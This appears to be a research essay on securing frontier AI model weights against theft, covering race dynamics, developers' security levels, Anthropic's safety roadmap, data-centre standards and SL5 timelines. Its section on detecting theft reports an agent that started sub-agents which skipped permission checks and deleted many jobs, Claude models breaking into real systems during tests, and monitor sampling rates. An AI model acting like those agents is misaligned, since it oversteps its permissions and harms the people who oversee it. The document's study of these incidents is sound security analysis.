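Some people think strong security could make a race between rivals worse. One of tlevin's critics, addressed as habryka in a reply, argued that a country that can't steal its competitor's model also can't check how good it is, and that the best outcome might be for the major nations to have access to each other's models. The critic wasn't confident about this, and said it was unclear whether protecting models would make a race better or worse.

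Nuclear weapons illustrate the argument. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be disastrous, each invests more to be safe, sees the other's investment, and invests more again. If they could count each other's weapons, they could stop. A defender of security replied that a country that steals a model acquires it, whereas counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any. A stolen model can also speed up research on the next one, while warheads don't help much in building more warheads. The critic agreed that this made spreading such models dangerous, but expected computing power to matter more than the weights, which would make the comparison fit better.

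Security also raises the stakes of winning, because the winner keeps an advantage that it would lose if a rival could steal its model within weeks, and the loser has more to fear. *Peter Jordan's quick takes* makes the same point about investment, since a company has more reason to spend billions on a model if fewer people can steal it. But Jordan noticed that states could almost certainly steal the leading companies' models, so by this reasoning nobody should be investing much, and yet OpenAI was raising $40 billion. The fear of theft apparently isn't slowing companies down much, so removing it shouldn't speed them up much either. Governments might respond more to the risk of theft, because they care more about how long an advantage lasts.

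The case for security is that it gives the leader time, as in tlevin's numbers, but the benefit depends on the size of the lead. Suppose instead that two countries have equal computing power and one is only two months ahead. The leader would finish in 8 months at full speed and its rival in 10, so even perfect security lets the leader use at most a fifth of its capacity for safety. The larger prize would still frighten both sides. Security therefore seems likely to calm a race with a large lead but could make a close one worse.

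One suggested remedy for the critic's worry about knowledge is to give rivals limited access to each other's models over the internet, enough to test them but not to copy them. The critic liked this in principle, but pointed out that a country could connect its rival to a weaker model or hold back the strong one. Another participant thought that good enough verification was possible with considerable effort, and that spies might provide it anyway. A spy can report what a model does without stealing it, so security that stops theft doesn't have to leave the rival ignorant.

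*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, models two companies competing to develop a technology that could cause a disaster. In the model, a stable slowdown depends on some transparency about each other's progress and on each company being able to regard the other as trustworthy and rational. The model is simple and concerns companies, not states, but it gives some theoretical support to the view that a leader should want its rival to know roughly what it has, while making sure the rival can't take it.

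The commenter who imagined the tenfold speed-up thought the question was when extreme security would arrive, not whether to have it. In that scenario it arrives just after the theft, which may be the worst time. China already has a model that speeds up its research, so it is able to race. It can also no longer steal or inspect what America builds next, which gives it more reason to race if the critic is right.

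## Whether the work will be done in time

According to a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the company admits that it can't protect its weights from sophisticated insiders, or from states that attack with new chains of zero-days. It says no other leading AI developer can either. Anthropic can't know much about its rivals' defences, but outside estimates mostly support its claim. So the strict security that might protect very superhuman AI is still mostly unbuilt, and it has to be ready before AI research speeds up.

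### What developers claim to withstand

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which covers different attackers from RAND's similarly named SL3. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, while ASL-3 covers criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. In May 2025, the month it first applied the standard, Anthropic changed a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for handling dangerous models. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from ASL-3's protection. It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state has compromised.

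That is a large exclusion, because states would probably try to use insiders early. The exclusion may also cover people outside Anthropic, which runs its models on several providers' machines. A technician at one of these providers could have an insider's access.

Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people before anyone gets access. The public version of its report omits the caveats on six of them and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell whether, for instance, the limit on outgoing data has exceptions.

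Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that by early April its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Its security team then led a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

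Nobody outside the company has confirmed how much harder this made theft. But it shows that a developer can divert a large part of its workforce to security before any theft of its best model is publicly known.

Anthropic seems less prepared to notice a theft. One of its monitors reads the instructions and answers of AI systems working inside the company. It checks 25 per cent of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. In one case, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a very sensitive cluster. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone, but a thief could copy a file without removing anything.

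An outside researcher from METR spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about the incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. The first happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, and Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The tests ran on another company's systems, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, but they are better evidence that a company may learn of a serious breach months late.

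In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data-labeling suppliers also broke in, using a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The contractors did not get any model weights, and Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of learning of the break-in.

Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. The outside estimates of their security are informal and more than a year old. In April 2025 Dean estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for weights and that Google might be at SL3. A month later Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that the most advanced might have some of SL4, and that a few were much further behind. She added that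 even at Google, regarded by many as a leader in security, an engineer had taken more than 500 documents about chip designs the year before. OpenAI has since tightened its security after one incident and had another within weeks, so it has probably not moved far beyond these estimates.

### Goals that replaced commitments

The first versions of Anthropic's policy promised more than the current one. They required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a certain level of capability. The company left the highest levels undefined and hoped that governments would be helping by the time those levels were needed. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, and cites RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have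 defined its top levels loosely enough to meet them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and to grade its own progress on them. The AI commentator Zvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. There is a case for dropping a promise that nobody could keep, but the old promise might have forced Anthropic to stop and wait for its security to catch up, which a goal can't do.

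Anthropic (2026) lists the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. These are the ones most relevant to theft, plus one on testing for comparison.

| Goal | Due date | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with the physical security of data centres newly added |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development, and have AI search them for insiders and intruders | 1 January 2027 | Open |
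| Build a small prototype of research under extreme security | 15 May 2026, then 30 September 2026 | Built, but without matching physical security |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an answer | 30 September 2026 | Built and running on real traffic |
| Find ways around the safeguards against biological weapons at least as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

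The third goal is the closest to SL5, because it involves isolated networks. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company postponed the goal's first phase by four and a half months so that it could use the same resources to harden its present systems. It had also become sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

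By October it had made more progress than that suggests. It had built the prototype, studied the systems that would take longest to change, and begun introducing some of the necessary controls. It also planned to run some models on isolated systems soon. But most of the effort went into measuring how much productivity its staff would lose, and it put off the physical controls in favour of other work.

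The postponement was probably sensible, since Anthropic has to stop the attackers it already has. But some job will always be more urgent than preparing for a stronger attacker who may come in two years, so a company that keeps postponing the slow work for this reason will never start it.

The fourth goal resembles the check that Rinberg and colleagues proposed for catching weights hidden in answers, but Anthropic wants it mainly to detect whether somebody has tampered with a model or replaced it. While building it, the company began to sign all of its internal model traffic, and this has already caught one harmless fault.

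### Standards that nobody has to follow

A government or an insurer that wanted to require strong security for AI data centres would first need a standard to cite. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, compared the most widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains leading models. It found that the standards were not designed for such sites, so developers either treat them as ordinary data centres or make up their own rules.

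Ordinary security standards concentrate on traffic that enters or leaves a building. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between the chips inside, and there may be too much of it for the usual inspection tools. The standards also pay too little attention to checkpoints, the portable copies of a half-trained model that a developer saves so that training can resume after a failure. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, report that hardware in the newest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so developers have good reason to save checkpoints often. A thief who can't reach the running model may find it easier to copy a checkpoint.

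Guo and Tomlinson wrote their document for NIST, the US government's standards agency, which published it as a draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It describes the main threats to AI data centres and suggests basic protections, such as limiting how fast data can leave high-security sites. NIST presents the draft as groundwork for guidelines it has not yet issued.

| Document | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who must follow it |
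|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, February 2026 | How existing standards fit a site that one company uses to train models | Shared sites, and sites that run models for customers | Nobody |
| SL5 Task Force's version 0.1, March 2026 | The parts of SL5 that take longest | The parts that a company can add later | Nobody, unless a company chooses to |
| NIST's draft, July 2026 | Computers, networks and storage | Buildings, power and cooling, suppliers, staff | Nobody, since companies may use it voluntarily |

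The government's draft omits nearly all the security measures that take years to put in place. NIST says a separate effort will cover them, but companies are already building data centres. For now, the only detailed guidance on those measures at the SL5 level comes from the SL5 Task Force.

The foundation recommends adapting an existing standard instead of writing a new one. NIST already has a strict set of controls for government computer systems, and specialists could add a supplement for AI. That would be faster, and auditors would already know most of the controls. But the adapted standard would cover the slow parts only if the supplement went well beyond the usual rules for data centres, which rarely deal adequately with radio signals leaking from equipment.

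### How a forecast from 2025 has held up

The dates in Dean's *Security Forecast* are best read as what might happen if AI advances as fast as in AI 2027. Dean expected American companies to move from SL2 to SL3 in 2026, mainly by limiting outgoing data. He expected China to steal the best American model in early 2027. With top-priority help from the government, partly in response to the theft, the United States would take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5 for weights. Protecting research methods at that level would take until 2028.

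He had China reaching SL5 a few months before the United States, because by then its AI work would be concentrated in one zone. American data centres are far more scattered. Anthropic similarly attributes its own difficulties to continually adding computing power from providers whose security varies.

Dean's forecast has been reasonably accurate so far on outgoing data. Anthropic first limited it somewhat earlier than he expected, and tightened the limits in 2026. The forecast has been less accurate on insiders. SL3, as Dean defines it, requires stopping insiders, and Anthropic doesn't claim to stop sophisticated ones. So at least one leading company is probably still short of SL3 at the end of 2026, and the 12 months to SL5 haven't started.

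Dean also polled security professionals anonymously at AI security workshops. They largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and that companies would probably need government assistance to reach SL5. They agreed somewhat less that reaching SL5 would take top-priority assistance and more than six months. Attendees are more likely than most to worry about theft, but they also know more about how companies protect their systems.

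Dean's 12-month figure is at the optimistic end of the estimates. Thiergart said in 2025 that building the infrastructure for SL5 was a massive effort that needed to happen in one to two years, and that people were probably about three years late in starting. Dean's figure is plausible only because, in his scenario, superhuman AI helps with security and the government treats the work as urgent. It would also require some of the buildings and chips to be suitable already.

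### Two calendars

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to adopt its standard by 2028 or 2029, and to finish the change within six months of deciding to. A company that starts immediately would then have SL5 in place by mid-2028 if adoption becomes possible at the start of 2028, or by mid-2030 if it becomes possible only at the end of 2029.

In its roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its models could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers, including in AI. A developer with such a model would have a precursor in the fullest sense. Early 2027 is the early end of the range. Many people expect automated AI research to come years later, and the other two dates in the table are assumptions chosen to cover that possibility.

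| When AI automates AI research | SL5 in force by mid-2028 | SL5 in force by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| End of March 2027 | 15 months too late | 39 months too late |
| End of 2028 | 6 months early | 18 months too late |
| End of 2031 | 42 months early | 18 months early |

If Anthropic's earliest date is right, even the faster plan would be too late to protect the precursor. Thiergart said in 2025 that AI as capable as people might be less than two years away, and that superintelligence would probably follow within one or a few years. On that schedule, very superhuman AI would arrive from about 2028 onwards. The plan might deliver SL5 just in time to protect it, but a state that had stolen the precursor would by then be building its own very superhuman AI.

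Anthropic's own goals have a similar gap. It expects to have finished most of them, including the isolated prototype and the central records, by the time its models can automate research. It doesn't list the company-wide hardening among these, which is due in July 2027, some months after the earliest date Anthropic gives for automation.

The dates also assume that a company knows when to switch to strict security. Anthropic's experience suggests that knowing when will be hard. It planned to tighten its safeguards whenever a model crossed a set level of capability, but found that it couldn't always tell whether a model near a level had crossed it. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder. By August its best task-based tests were no longer informative because the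 models did too well on them.

If a company recognises a precursor three months after it exists and then needs six months to adopt SL5, the model spends nine months under weaker protection. That is far longer than the two months a thief has under Dean's test. To avoid any gap, the company has to adopt SL5 before it is sure it has a precursor, and risk slowing itself down for nothing.

### Why companies wait

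Under strict security, a researcher who now runs an experiment on a whim would have to wait for approval and could not take most of the data with them. A false alarm could lock them out for an afternoon. Safety research could suffer more than other work because much of it involves probing how the most capable model behaves, and a company would most want to restrict access to that model.

A leading company also worries about its rivals. If it is *L* months ahead and security slows its research by a fraction *s* while rivals carry on as before, its lead lasts

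$$\frac{L}{s} \text{ months}$$

A 10 per cent slowdown uses up a four-month lead in 40 months, a 25 per cent slowdown in 16 and a 50 per cent slowdown in eight. This favours building the option early and switching it on late, since a 25 per cent slowdown for the final year uses up only three of the four months. It also explains the temptation to delay switching it on for as long as possible.

The formula leaves out the risk that a rival steals the model, which would end the lead at once. But the company faces a certain slowdown and only a risk of theft. Much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, so a company that weighs only its own losses will choose less security than everyone else would want.

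Some of the simplest rules would take too long to adopt. Thiergart says, for example, that companies have no time to move their supply chains to the United States, so they will have to compensate for using foreign parts in other ways.

### What could hurry them

A publicly known theft would probably change companies' priorities quickly. In Dean's scenario, the American government learns of China's theft within a month. But real governments and companies may take years to notice a theft, and could then protect only the next model.

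A policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 counts the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident" (Anthropic, 2026). If governments adopted this definition and required companies to report such incidents, a theft at one company could alert the others, provided the company noticed it.

Governments could also reward companies for improving security. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, to data centres that reach a certain level of security. She also wants intelligence agencies to test the defences. The electricity and building incentives look especially useful because companies care about power and permits when they plan a site, which is also when shielding and secure entrances are cheapest to add. Companies might also prepare because, if a government ever decides to take over or join the most advanced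 AI work, it will probably prefer a partner whose sites it doesn't have to rebuild.

Anthropic's effort in April is the strongest evidence so far of what makes a company hurry to improve its security. It followed the company's recognition that it had built something worth stealing, rather than a known theft or a new law. If each more capable model has this effect, security will improve as AI does, though always a little late and mostly in ways that engineers can finish in a few months.

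Slowing AI development would also help, by giving security more time. Anthropic argues that security has to mature faster than capabilities advance, and gives this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable way to pace AI development. By 15 January 2027, it plans to publish either proposals for governments or an explanation of why it decided not to. But to close even the smallest gap in the first row of the table, every leading developer would have to hold back for 15 months. OpenAI's pause in September lasted 11 days, which was enough to repair software but not to construct anything.

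### What AI labour can shorten

Anthropic's goals also include a small comparison of work that AI can speed up with work that it can't. The company built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and compared it with outside testers working for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the testers had weeks to months. Anthropic met this goal almost three months early. Anthropic graded itself, and tricking a model is different from stealing one, but testing is a large part of security work and this is good evidence that AI can shorten it.

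AI could similarly speed up rewriting software for isolated networks and drafting the supplements that the foundation recommends. It could also design buildings and review chips before manufacture. It can't make a factory produce a chip much faster, or shorten the years a new employee needs to build a record of good conduct.

The parts that AI can't speed up soon dominate the total. Suppose that a project takes *T* months, that its steps follow one another, and that AI does a share *a* of the work ten times faster. The new duration is

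$$T\left(1 - a + \frac{a}{10}\right)$$

A 24-month project would take about 20 months if AI can speed up a fifth of the work, 13 months if it can speed up half and 7 months if it can speed up four fifths. Even infinitely fast AI would leave 12 months of work if it could speed up only half. So Dean's 12 months from SL3 to SL5 are credible for a company that has already built suitable sites and ordered suitable chips, because most of the remaining work is software and procedure. A company that starts with ordinary buildings shouldn't expect its AI to get it to SL5 in a year.

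Some companies are making these choices now. In October 2026 Anthropic added the physical security of data centres to its goals because it is building more of its own. It can build shielding and secure entrances into those sites without yet asking researchers to work under strict rules, so this part of SL5 costs money but hardly slows research. Anthropic's prototype, however, concentrated on the burden on researchers and left the physical controls for later. The results may help persuade the company to adopt strict security one day, but it could have measured that burden at almost any time, whereas the walls have to be right from the start.
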